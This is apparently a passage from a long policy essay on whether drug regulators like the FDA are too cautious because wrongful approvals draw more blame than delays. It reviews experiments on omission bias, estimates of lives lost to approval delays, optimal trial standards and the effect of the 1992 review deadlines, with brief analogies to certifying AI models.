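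Most people gave an answer well below 9. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that those who showed this reluctance would accept about 5 deaths per 10,000 on average, and some would accept none. People became even more reluctant when told that certain children were at special risk from the vaccine, although the overall death rate was the same and no test could identify those children. They became much less reluctant when told that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. So people seem to object partly to moving harm from one child to another. Approving a drug usually moves harm in this way, because the patients it injures are mostly not the ones it saves.

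Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, dispute that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. They argue that earlier researchers collected answers in a way that made opposition look more common than it was. When 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults chose between balanced risks from vaccinating and not vaccinating, clear majorities in both groups chose to vaccinate. People's choices followed the regret they expected to feel, which led some towards the vaccine and others away from it.

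This seriously challenges omission bias as an account of people's choices, but less so as an account of whom they blame. Expected blame may also explain some of the reluctance to act that does exist. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a study of parents' vaccine decisions, reports that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and links this to the greater blame they expected for side effects.

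The rules determine what counts as an omission. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which things would change unless people acted, and people favoured the change. Under the automatic-approval rule that applied to drugs before 1962, omission bias would therefore have favoured letting thalidomide through. A similar rule for AI models would also shift the bias towards approval, though perhaps not completely, because Baron and Ritov found a separate preference for the status quo.

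### Victims with names

Critics of the FDA often add that people respond more strongly to a named victim than to a number. The classic evidence is an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007. They paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire and invited them to give some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. People who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave an average of $1.14.

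Later studies have supported the identifiable victim effect much less than omission bias. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

The failed replication does little to weaken the critics' argument. Their main claim is that people don't know that a delay has killed anyone, but every participant in these experiments knew that somebody was suffering. The experiments also measured generosity rather than blame. They do, however, weaken the idea that a campaign against delay would succeed if it showed people individual victims instead of statistics.

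Better evidence on blame comes from studies of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. When a drug approval turns out badly in public, a reasonable risk looks like a mistake. A refusal usually has no known outcome, so this bias rarely hurts the official who refuses.

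### Experiments on officials

Very few experiments ask people to judge a regulator for approving or delaying something. A direct test would have every participant read about the same drug and the same number of deaths, vary whether approval or delay caused the deaths, and ask how severely to punish the official. Most existing experiments instead ask participants to imagine being the official.

Spranca and colleagues gave 48 people the roles of physician, patient and public health official in turn. An infection carried a 20% risk of brain damage and the treatment a 15% risk, or the other way round. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100. In the official's role, their average ratings were as follows:

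| Option | When it was the safer option | When it was the riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | +46 | −68 |
| Do nothing | +62 | −38 |

People judged treating to be worse than doing nothing at either level of risk. The gap was wider for the official than for the physician or patient, but not significantly so. The bias rarely changed which option people preferred. Across all three roles, they favoured doing nothing in 13% of the comparisons where it was riskier, and treating in 2% of those where treating was riskier.

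A larger experiment suggests that responsibility for others can push people towards action. Researchers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, asked 2,400 people to imagine a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance, according to Scientific American. Participants who played a parent, a physician or a medical director setting guidelines for many patients were more likely to choose the vaccine than those who played a patient choosing for themselves. If this carries over to regulators, their role may make them less prone to omission bias than patients are, at least when nobody threatens to punish them.

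Philip Tetlock and colleagues came closer to measuring blame in 2000. Their participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars to save a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he refused, and disapproved even if he saved the boy after long deliberation. Refusal can therefore attract strong blame when people can see who suffers. But the administrator was weighing a life against money, while a drug regulator can say that refusing a drug protects other patients.

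### Choosing to do nothing when somebody can punish

One laboratory experiment tests the claim that certifiers respond to punishment. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) gave one player, the owner, a dollar and gave another, the taker, 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing. Letting the time run out was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

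When no punishment was possible, 28% of takers let the time run out, compared with 51% when a third player could fine them up to 30 cents. In a repeat that also allowed an even split, the share rose from 21% to 49%. Takers had good reason to let the time run out, because the third player fined them about 14 cents on average for doing so and about 21 cents for taking 90 cents. The lower fine depended on the taker not having acted, since the average fine was 30 cents when takers could reach the same 85-cent outcome only by choosing it.

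People chose a result that was worse for everyone because it attracted less punishment, which is the behaviour the FDA's critics describe. The stakes were small, and the reported statistics imply that the main experiment had only about 90 takers and the repeat about 70. Some third players may also have punished takers less because they seemed to have missed the deadline by accident. A regulator's slow review might also look like an accident, but a refusal letter could not.

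Only the onlookers judged doing nothing less harshly than acting. The owners, who lost the money, rated running out of time about as wrong as acting. Patients who know that a delay has harmed them may then be as angry as patients injured by an approved drug. But officials mostly answer to onlookers, such as legislators and newspaper readers.

### How much omission bias could move a threshold

A rough calculation shows how far biases of this size could distort approval. In the earlier example, where the right approval threshold is 20%, blaming harm from acting more heavily lowers the threshold as follows:

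| Evidence | Weight on harm from acting, relative to harm from not acting | Threshold falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| Fines in DeScioli and colleagues | about 1.5 | about 14% |
| Official's ratings in Spranca and colleagues | about 1.8 | about 12% |
| Risk accepted by reluctant participants in Ritov and Baron | about 2 | about 11% |

These weights are crude because the ratings have no natural unit, the fines were for taking money, and the vaccination figure leaves out everyone who showed no reluctance. But all three are well below the eightfold difference that would cut the threshold to 3%.

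A difference that large would have to arise mainly because wrongful approvals are more visible than wrongful delays. Suppose that onlookers blame a harmful approval 1.5 times as much as an equally harmful delay, and that they notice every wrongful approval but only one wrongful delay in ten. The certifier then receives, on average, 15 times as much blame for a wrongful approval as for an equally harmful delay, and the threshold falls below 2%. Publicising wrongful delays could remove most of this distortion, even if omission bias did not change.

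### Dislike of uncertain risks

In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2014), the economists W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard use these biases to criticize drug approval more broadly. They argue that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from acting, dislikes uncertain risks and wants to avoid blame, and that each of these tendencies makes the others worse.

One example is a drug that has a 15% chance of saving a patient and a 10% chance of killing them, so taking it raises the chance of survival by five percentage points. A regulator who counts a death from the drug as 1.5 times as bad as a death from the disease would see no net benefit in approving it, and would refuse it at any higher weight.

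Their more original point is about ambiguous risks, whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. Suppose one treatment is known to work half the time. Another is new, and its success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. A patient who needs one treatment now and another later should try the new one first:

1. It has a 50% chance of working the first time, the same as the old treatment.
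2. If it works, it probably has a high success rate, and the chance that it will work again rises to 67%.
3. If it fails, the patient switches to the old treatment and has a 50% chance the second time.

This plan averages 1.08 successes, compared with 1 from using the old treatment twice. The uncertainty is useful because the patient can learn from the first result and switch treatments.

Blame gives the regulator the opposite incentive. In another of their examples, a new drug has an expected 1% risk of a serious side effect, but there is a 10% chance that experience will show the risk to be 5% or more, in which case the regulator would withdraw it. If the drug stays on sale, its average risk is under 0.3%. Patients are better off with this drug than with one whose risk is certain to be 1%. However, the regulator who approves it has a 10% chance of having to withdraw it publicly, and in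 Carpenter's model withdrawal does not repair the agency's reputation. The advantage for patients depends on noticing the harm in time to stop it, so it disappears when the harm is irreversible.

There is little direct evidence that regulators behave this way. Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company and to choose between two otherwise identical chemicals used in medical scans. The old one was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, though scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. The old chemical would kill more patients on average, yet 57% of the judges chose it, mostly because they feared greater legal liability if the uncertain one killed someone. This shows that sophisticated people expect others to punish uncertain risks more than known ones. But the judges were thinking about lawsuits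 against a company, and 43% still chose the new chemical.

The only evidence from regulators themselves is Viscusi and Zeckhauser's recollection of a training course they ran for FDA officials just over three decades before they wrote the paper. When they asked why the officials did not want to base decisions on their best estimates of uncertain risks, the most common answer was that the officials did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. The paper gives no numbers, and the officials were describing their fears rather than their decisions. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also suspect that the FDA reasons from worst-case figures, as the Environmental Protection Agency has done, but they concede that such biases at the FDA are "not well documented".

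Their own figures show that the FDA's median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. Human psychology cannot have changed that much in ten years, which suggests that omission bias and dislike of ambiguity explain only part of how long approval takes.

### Pressure on reviewers

In surveys, FDA reviewers have complained mostly about pressure to approve drugs. In 1998 Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed faster approvals, sent a questionnaire to 172 of the agency's medical officers, the physicians who review drug applications. Lurie and Wolfe report in *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals* that 53 (31%) replied.

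Lurie and Wolfe asked the officers about drugs they had reviewed in the previous three years. Nineteen officers reported 27 drugs that they thought the FDA should not have approved. Five reported six drugs that they thought the agency should have approved but had not. Of the 38 officers who compared the pressure to approve new drugs with the pressure before 1995, 34 said it had grown. Thirteen officers reported 18 occasions on which a supervisor had asked them to change their opinion, usually towards approval. Eight said that superiors had told them not to present their own data or views to an advisory committee when doing so might have made approval less likely.

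Of the 38 officers who answered the question about speed, 26 said pressure to approve drugs faster came from the head office of the FDA's own drug centre, the most common answer. Half named Congress, slightly more than named the drug industry. Schmidt had complained in 1974 that Congress punished only approvals, but by 1998 it had passed two laws meant to speed up reviews.

The low response rate is a weakness, since unhappy officers had more reason to reply to Public Citizen. But even if none of the 119 who didn't reply had seen a wrongful approval, the 19 who reported one would be 11% of all those surveyed, still a substantial share. A bigger problem is that the questions about pressure covered only pressure to approve. Lurie and Wolfe also asked about drugs approved too fast, but none of their seven topics covered drugs approved too slowly. Some officers volunteered a different view. One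 called the faster approvals "long overdue", and another thought standards had risen.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, found a milder version of the same pattern in a survey of drug reviewers for a report published in 2003. About 400 reviewers replied, a little under half of those contacted. Eighteen per cent of respondents said they had at some point felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality.

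In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in research, sent questionnaires to 5,918 FDA scientists, and 997 (17%) replied. Of these, 18% said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or their conclusions in an agency document. This figure is weaker evidence about drug approval because the survey also covered staff who worked on food and medical devices, and the question did not specify the direction of the changes.

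Together, the surveys make it unlikely that fear of approving was the main pressure on reviewers in these years. They fit the complaints of the FDA physicians who testified in 1974, and Prendergast's model of officials who find it safer to give in. But most reviewers do not make the final decision, and no comparable survey covers the commissioners and centre directors who do.

### Physicians who found the agency slow

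Doctors outside the FDA complained instead that it was too slow to approve new drugs and devices. Majorities said so in a series of polls of medical specialists, starting with cancer and heart specialists, that the Competitive Enterprise Institute commissioned from 1995 onwards. The institute is a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation.

The sponsor wanted this answer as much as Public Citizen wanted the opposite one. Specialists are also unusual in that they can name treatments that their foreign colleagues use but they cannot. They are among the few people who see the victims of delay. But unlike the FDA's reviewers, they don't see the confidential applications for drugs that turn out to be useless or dangerous.

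The two sets of surveys conflict less than they seem to. An agency can be slow because it demands a lot of evidence, even while its managers press individual reviewers to finish and approve. The cancer and heart specialists were also surveyed before most of the speedup that the medical officers complained about in 1998. Their opinion that the FDA was slow supports the claim that delay was excessive, but it doesn't show that blame caused the delay.

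### What the public wants from AI developers

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in AI for the sake of safety. In spring 2025, Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, asked about 3,000 adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

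Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, polled 2,000 American adults on a question closer to the scaling decision. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5% supported fast development without regulation.

Such answers suggest that the public would support a certifier who held back a powerful model. They do not show blame asymmetry, because people who believe that superhuman AI could kill millions would be consistent in wanting harsher punishment for approving it than for delaying it. The Gallup question also presented slower development as the tradeoff for safety, without mentioning any treatment or invention that people might have to wait for. A question that mentioned one would test whether people still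 support delay when its victims are easier to imagine.

Even a poll that asked directly about blame would not measure the consequences officials face. A respondent who would be furious about a harmful approval cannot demote the official who signed it. The consequences depend on legislators, editors and superiors, whose wishes can differ from the public's. According to Lurie and Wolfe, an FDA medical officer wrote to the *Washington Post* in August 1998 with concerns about the approval process, and the agency asked him to resign, then withdrew the request. A government tester who advised against releasing an AI model might likewise face pressure from an impatient boss even if four-fifths of the public supported the advice.

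## How cautious drug approval should be: estimates of lives lost each way

Whether the FDA is too cautious depends on how many patients die waiting for good drugs, and how many more would die from bad drugs if the agency approved drugs more readily. Researchers have to estimate both numbers by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different policy, because surveys of reviewers, doctors and the public can't supply them. The estimates depend heavily on which alternative policy the researchers imagine.

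### Counting the deaths from one delay

To estimate the deaths from a delay, an analyst chooses a drug, a date on which the regulator could have approved it, and the number of lives it saves each year. The analyst then multiplies that number by the length of the delay in years.

In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a type of heart drug called a beta-blocker, for preventing second heart attacks. Researchers had published a trial seven months earlier in which it reduced deaths. The agency estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, used that figure to estimate that the seven-month delay led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He added that evidence for this use of beta-blockers went back to 1974. Counting from that year, he estimated 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, several times the casualties of thalidomide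 and the other major drug disasters combined.

Small changes to the assumptions move the total a long way:

| Assumptions | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|
| The FDA could have approved timolol when the trial appeared (Gieringer) | 3,800–5,800 |
| The same, but a competent review takes four months | 1,600–2,500 |
| The FDA could have approved it in 1974 (Gieringer) | 45,500–70,000 |
| The same, but only a quarter of the possible lives are saved because few patients get the drug | 11,400–17,500 |

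Slow uptake is a realistic assumption. By Gieringer's own account, only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control with treatment in the early 1960s, years after the first effective drugs appeared. The figure reached 45% or more after a public education campaign in the 1970s. Propranolol was already on sale, and doctors could legally have prescribed it to heart attack patients. Gieringer thinks few would have done so before the FDA approved that use, but many had already prescribed it for angina without approval.

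The choice of 1974 is the most doubtful assumption. An analyst who picks timolol already knows that it worked. A regulator that approved drugs on such early evidence would also have approved others that looked equally promising and then failed. In the 1980s, for example, doctors had good reason to believe that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs that did this, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate among heart attack survivors. The FDA had already approved both. An estimate of the lives lost by waiting for better evidence has to subtract the deaths from drugs like these.

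Gieringer also estimated how many deaths approval delays caused across all drugs. He judged that by 1977, drugs introduced since 1950 were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 Americans, mostly from high blood pressure and stroke. If they had all arrived a year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade. Approval times for important drugs ran from 8 to 19 months, so he estimated 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He compared this with the 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade that Americans avoided by having a stricter regulator than other rich countries.

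The gap is large, but the two sides are not comparable. Gieringer counted the entire approval time as avoidable, although any regulator needs some time to read an application. He also acknowledged that most of the lives saved came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. His figure therefore estimates how many people would have died if those drugs had been delayed, and most of those deaths never happened. His count of harms includes only known accidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Deaths caused by encainide and flecainide would have been easy to miss in such a count, because the patients already had heart disease that could have killed them. However, he also understated the harm from delay by leaving out non-fatal illness and drugs that companies never developed.

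### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

Sam Peltzman, the Chicago economist whose work Friedman publicised in *Newsweek*, asked whether the 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had left consumers better off overall, rather than choosing individual drugs to examine. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs based on new chemicals each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 each year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman attributed most of this fall to the law.

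He then needed to know how much the law had saved people by keeping useless drugs off the market. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes how he used sales to find out. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors discovered that it didn't work. Peltzman compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs. His annual estimates were:

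| Effect of the 1962 law | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | gain of about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | loss of $300–400 million |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | loss of about $50 million |

These figures measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) presented the $300–400 million as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman had not derived it by counting patients. He treated safety separately and more tentatively, and suggested that Americans would probably be better off with a higher risk of another thalidomide disaster in exchange for faster access to major advances.

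The FDA and other critics replied that the fall in new drugs had begun before the law took effect. Countries without the law saw a similar fall. Thalidomide may also have made companies more careful without any legal requirement. Peltzman knew about the earlier decline and tried to allow for it by modelling how many new drugs companies would have introduced as demand grew. A later study by Steven Wiggins, which Gieringer cites, used only data from the 1970s and still found that regulation had cut new drug introductions by 60%. Even if other causes explained half of Peltzman's losses, the remaining loss would be $175–225 million a year, compared with a gain of $100 million.

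The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, and that only less useful ones had disappeared. Peltzman answered that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a statistically significant change.

A more damaging objection is that Peltzman used sales to judge whether drugs work. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients with a disease often can't tell whether a drug helped them or they got better on their own. Doctors kept prescribing DES for years after a controlled trial in 1953 found that it did not work, so his test would have classed it as useful.

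The same evidence can support opposite conclusions. After 1962, doctors bought less of each new drug at launch. Peltzman counted the drop as a loss because he thought that limits on advertising had deprived doctors of useful information. But if the earlier advertising had exaggerated the drugs' benefits, the drop was a gain. The trials that the law required also gave doctors better evidence about the drugs they did prescribe, and sales figures are a poor measure of the value of that evidence. An economist on the staff of the Dorsen panel concluded that the available evidence could not settle whether the law had helped or harmed consumers overall, and that still seems right.

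Faster approval is clearly very valuable for some products. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that returns to his question, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Few drugs, however, come up for approval during a pandemic.

### Wardell's comparisons with Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, had a better way to separate the effects of regulation from the general slowdown in research. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he compared the drugs that reached each country between 1962 and 1971. Britain had similar medical standards and its own drug industry, but it regulated more lightly after thalidomide. *The Drug Regulation Act* (Ascik, 1978) gives the counts. Of the 82 drugs that both countries had, 43 arrived first in Britain, 25 first in America, and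 14 in the same year. Another 98 drugs were available in only one country, 77 of them in Britain.

These figures only count drugs, and many of the 77 may have added little to existing treatments. Wardell therefore reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. He also surveyed doctors and found that British doctors considered the drugs important, while most American doctors had not heard of them. This is some of the best direct evidence that the victims of delay are hard to see, since doctors who have not heard of a drug can't tell which of their patients it would have helped.

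In September 1974 the FDA conceded part of the argument. Crout, sitting beside Wardell at a Senate hearing, said the agency would modify its 1973 claim that Americans were missing nothing important. His reason was that some drugs sold only abroad were more effective, safer or more convenient. He called the lag an inevitable result of the legal standards and opposed repealing them.

Wardell's estimates of lives lost are less reliable than his counts. The FDA had cited practolol, a beta-blocker that seriously harmed some British patients, as a danger from which the agency's caution had protected Americans. In *Rx* (1979), Wardell replied that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. The timolol trial later supported his view that beta-blockers protect such patients, but assuming optimal use is optimistic. Practolol's side effects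 were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain, and by then many people with less serious conditions had taken it.

Wardell also complained that in 1969 an FDA reviewer had stopped a company from testing whether aspirin prevents further heart attacks, and that the government had to start its own trial five years later. He expected the result to show how much harm the delay had done. But when the trial ended in 1980, it found no reduction in deaths. Later trials showed that aspirin does help. An estimate of the deaths from this delay would have been high in 1979, close to zero in 1980, and high again by the end of the decade.

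Part of a drug lag can occur before a company seeks approval. The epilepsy drug valproate went on sale in France in 1967, but the FDA did not approve it until 1978. No American company tried to get approval until Abbott Laboratories agreed to run a study in 1974. Ascik blames the FDA for the years before 1974 too, because he thinks the cost of approval deterred companies. A small market or difficulties with patents could have had the same effect. Valproate also turned out to cause birth defects when women took it during pregnancy, which makes it harder to estimate what Americans lost by waiting.

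The gap with Britain later narrowed in the number of drugs available in only one of the two countries. *The drug lag*, an update of Wardell's comparison, reports that between 1977 and 1987, 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in America. Britain still introduced far more drugs first, 114 against 41. The British experience makes it likely that America was too cautious about heart and asthma drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. It doesn't show how much caution would have been right, since Britain could also have been too strict, or too lax with other kinds of drugs.

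### A standard that depends on the disease

Practolol could be worth its risks after a heart attack but not for a mild complaint. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat accounted for this difference when they estimated how strict drug trials should be. Their article, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), grew out of a working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) that sets out the calculation in detail.

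In their model, a company tests a drug against a placebo or an existing treatment, with the same number of patients in each group. The drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. The regulator approves it if the patients who took it do better than the other group by more than a set margin. A wide margin keeps out most useless drugs but also some that work. The false-approval rate is the chance that a useless drug passes, and the usual limit is 2.5%.

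The best trial is the one that minimises the expected harm to patients:

Expected harm = ½ × (F·N·s + n·s) + ½ × (M·N·v + 0.00004·n·N·v)

Here F is the false-approval rate, and M is the chance of refusing a drug that works. N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each group of the trial. Each patient suffers harm s from taking a useless drug, or harm v from going without a working one. The two halves come from assuming that the drug has a 50% chance of working.

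The first bracket covers a useless drug, which harms everyone who takes it after approval and the patients who take it in the trial. The second covers a working drug. Patients lose its benefit if the regulator refuses it, and lose some of that benefit during the trial. The loss from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group is 4% of the loss from a permanent refusal.

Disease severity enters through v, which the researchers calculated from American health statistics for 2010:

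v = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

A year of disability counts for more when the condition is worse. On a scale where death is 1, a year with mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and a year in the terminal phase of cancer without medication counts as 0.519. Applying the same formula to injuries from medical treatment gave a value of 0.07 for s, which the analysis used for every drug.

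The working paper gives results for 25 leading causes of death. The last row here shows a conventional trial for comparison:

| Disease | Severity (v) | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate | Chance of refusing a working drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
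| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Conventional trial | – | 1,345 | 2.5% | 10% |

The published article gives similar ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Going without a working drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad for a patient as taking a useless one (0.71 against 0.07). By the earlier threshold formula, the regulator should therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 91%. For prostate cancer, going without a working drug is slightly less bad than taking a useless one, and the threshold is 42%. Waiting also does less harm to prostate cancer patients, so a larger trial that makes both errors less likely is worth the extra time.

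The best false-approval rate is above the usual 2.5% standard for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for five: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. But the list contains only major causes of death, and most drugs treat something less deadly, so it doesn't follow that the usual standard is too strict four times out of five.

The finding that the usual 2.5% limit on false approvals is too lax for prostate cancer also depends on enlarging the trial. With the conventional 1,345 patients per group, the researchers' formula gives a best false-approval rate of about 4%, looser than the usual limit. The usual trial is not cautious enough for prostate cancer mainly because it includes too few patients. For milder conditions, the limit is too lax even at the conventional trial size. With the value for mild anaemia, the formula gives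 a best rate of about 0.7%.

### How far to trust the optimal rates

The best rate depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that assuming 60% work would raise the best rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. By their formula, it would fall to roughly 9% if a quarter of the drugs worked, and to roughly 4% if one in ten did.

A looser standard could also attract weaker drugs and so lower the proportion that work, as in Carpenter and Ting's model. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a trial and considers profits of up to $800 million from a useless drug that gets approved. At a false-approval rate of 2.5%, a company that tests a drug it knows to be useless can expect to earn at most $20 million, far less than the trial costs. At 27.9%, it can expect up to $223 million,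 which would cover the cost. According to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), nearly all drugs approved under a standard this loose could be useless. Drugs for rare diseases often earn less, which would weaken the incentive to test useless ones.

Alex Tabarrok argues in *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the model understates the case for leniency. A looser standard would also make research more profitable and so lead to more good drugs. Doctors can also discover and correct a wrongful approval more easily than a wrongful refusal. He concludes that the FDA is far too conservative. That conclusion is fair for pancreatic cancer, but he gives little weight to the diseases for which the same model supports requiring more evidence.

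The FDA also does not apply the 2.5% standard to every drug. In *Rx*, Wardell says that the agency read the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials at 2.5% each, which is stricter than the best rate for any of the 25 diseases, including prostate cancer. But the FDA has accepted a single study of about 50 patients with a deadly brain infection, in which a drug cut the death rate from 70% to less than 30%. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's 2026 draft guidance lets companies agree on some trial designs that do not follow the usual limit on false approvals. The FDA therefore adjusts for severity to some extent, and the model measures the harm from a uniform rule better than it measures the agency's behaviour.

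### Excessive caution without fear

Habit and a wish to treat all companies alike could explain why the same error limit applied to fatal and mild diseases, even if officials did not fear blame. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that the conventional error rates came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good item does far less harm than withholding a cancer drug. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) notes that methods for weighing the two errors are more than 60 years old, but that drug developers hardly used them until recently.

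Such a rule would delay drugs for pancreatic cancer and approve remedies for mild complaints on too little evidence, even if nobody blamed officials for their decisions. The agency would look afraid to approve drugs to someone who studied only the cancer drugs, and captured by industry to someone who studied only the remedies for mild complaints. Unequal blame should instead push decisions in the same direction for all diseases, and most strongly where the people harmed by approved drugs are easiest to identify.

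Deaths from delay therefore aren't enough to show that blame caused the delay. The case would be stronger if approvals sped up when officials began to face consequences for lateness, while the drugs and the evidence required stayed the same. The review deadlines that Congress funded in 1992 come close to such a test, and economists have since used them to compare the lives saved by faster access with those lost to drugs later withdrawn.

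## How certifiers behave when deadlines, publicity or pay change

If certifiers respond to blame, their decisions should change when the penalties change. Penalties often change in drug regulation because patient groups come and go, Congress rewrites the rules and scandals break. But other things usually change at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether blame caused a change in decisions. Only one of the studies here, a trial with pollution auditors in India, changed the penalties at random.

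### Patient groups and news coverage

Carpenter's model of the FDA predicts faster approval when patients are well organised. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) compares the agency's review times across diseases, controlling for many clinical factors. Reviews were shorter when the richest organisation representing a disease was wealthier and when the news media covered the disease more. Review times also varied with the number of groups representing the disease, though not linearly. They did not vary with which party controlled Congress, its oversight committees or the presidency.

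This suggests that some victims of delay are much easier to see than others. When a disease has a rich charity and regular newspaper coverage, there are people who know which drug the agency is reviewing and can complain if it is late. If blame does lead to too much caution, the excess should be worst for diseases that nobody campaigns about.

But the study can't show that officials hurried because they feared criticism. Journalists may write more about a disease when a promising drug is on the way, and such a drug would probably get through review quickly anyway. Reviewers also learn from publicity how badly patients want a treatment, and a conscientious official would take that into account even if nobody could punish them.

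The lack of a party effect counts somewhat against the idea that officials respond mainly to Congress, but doesn't rule it out. Politicians of both parties can win attention by holding a hearing on a dangerous drug, so the threat of a hearing may stay the same when the majority changes.

### The deadlines of 1992

Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug. AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained (Olson, 2002), and Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months for standard drugs. The deadline for standard drugs was cut to 10 months from 1997.

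The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the law supplied money as well as deadlines, and the money alone may explain the faster reviews. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and a colleague (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. At that rate, about 420 extra people would account for the whole 14-month fall. The relationship can't hold indefinitely, since the FDA's drug centre added more than 1,300 employees between 1981 and 2005, which would imply a cut of 45 months. Even so, a shortage of reviewers explains much of the earlier delay without invoking fear.

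Staffing doesn't explain why approvals bunched just before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved. The table divides that chance by the chance in the same month of a review before the 1992 law, so a value of 2 means that approval had become twice as likely.

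| Type of drug and deadline | Two months before the deadline | Deadline month | Two months after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When the deadline for standard drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. It is hard to see how the drugs themselves could have caused this. Officials were clearly working to the deadline, although the pattern is imperfect, since approvals of priority drugs were also unusually common in months seven and nine.

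The FDA had less reason to hurry once a deadline had passed, because a late drug could no longer count towards the agency's target. For patients, an extra month of waiting is just as bad after the deadline as before it. The deadlines therefore made the FDA answerable for some delay, but not in proportion to the harm the delay caused.

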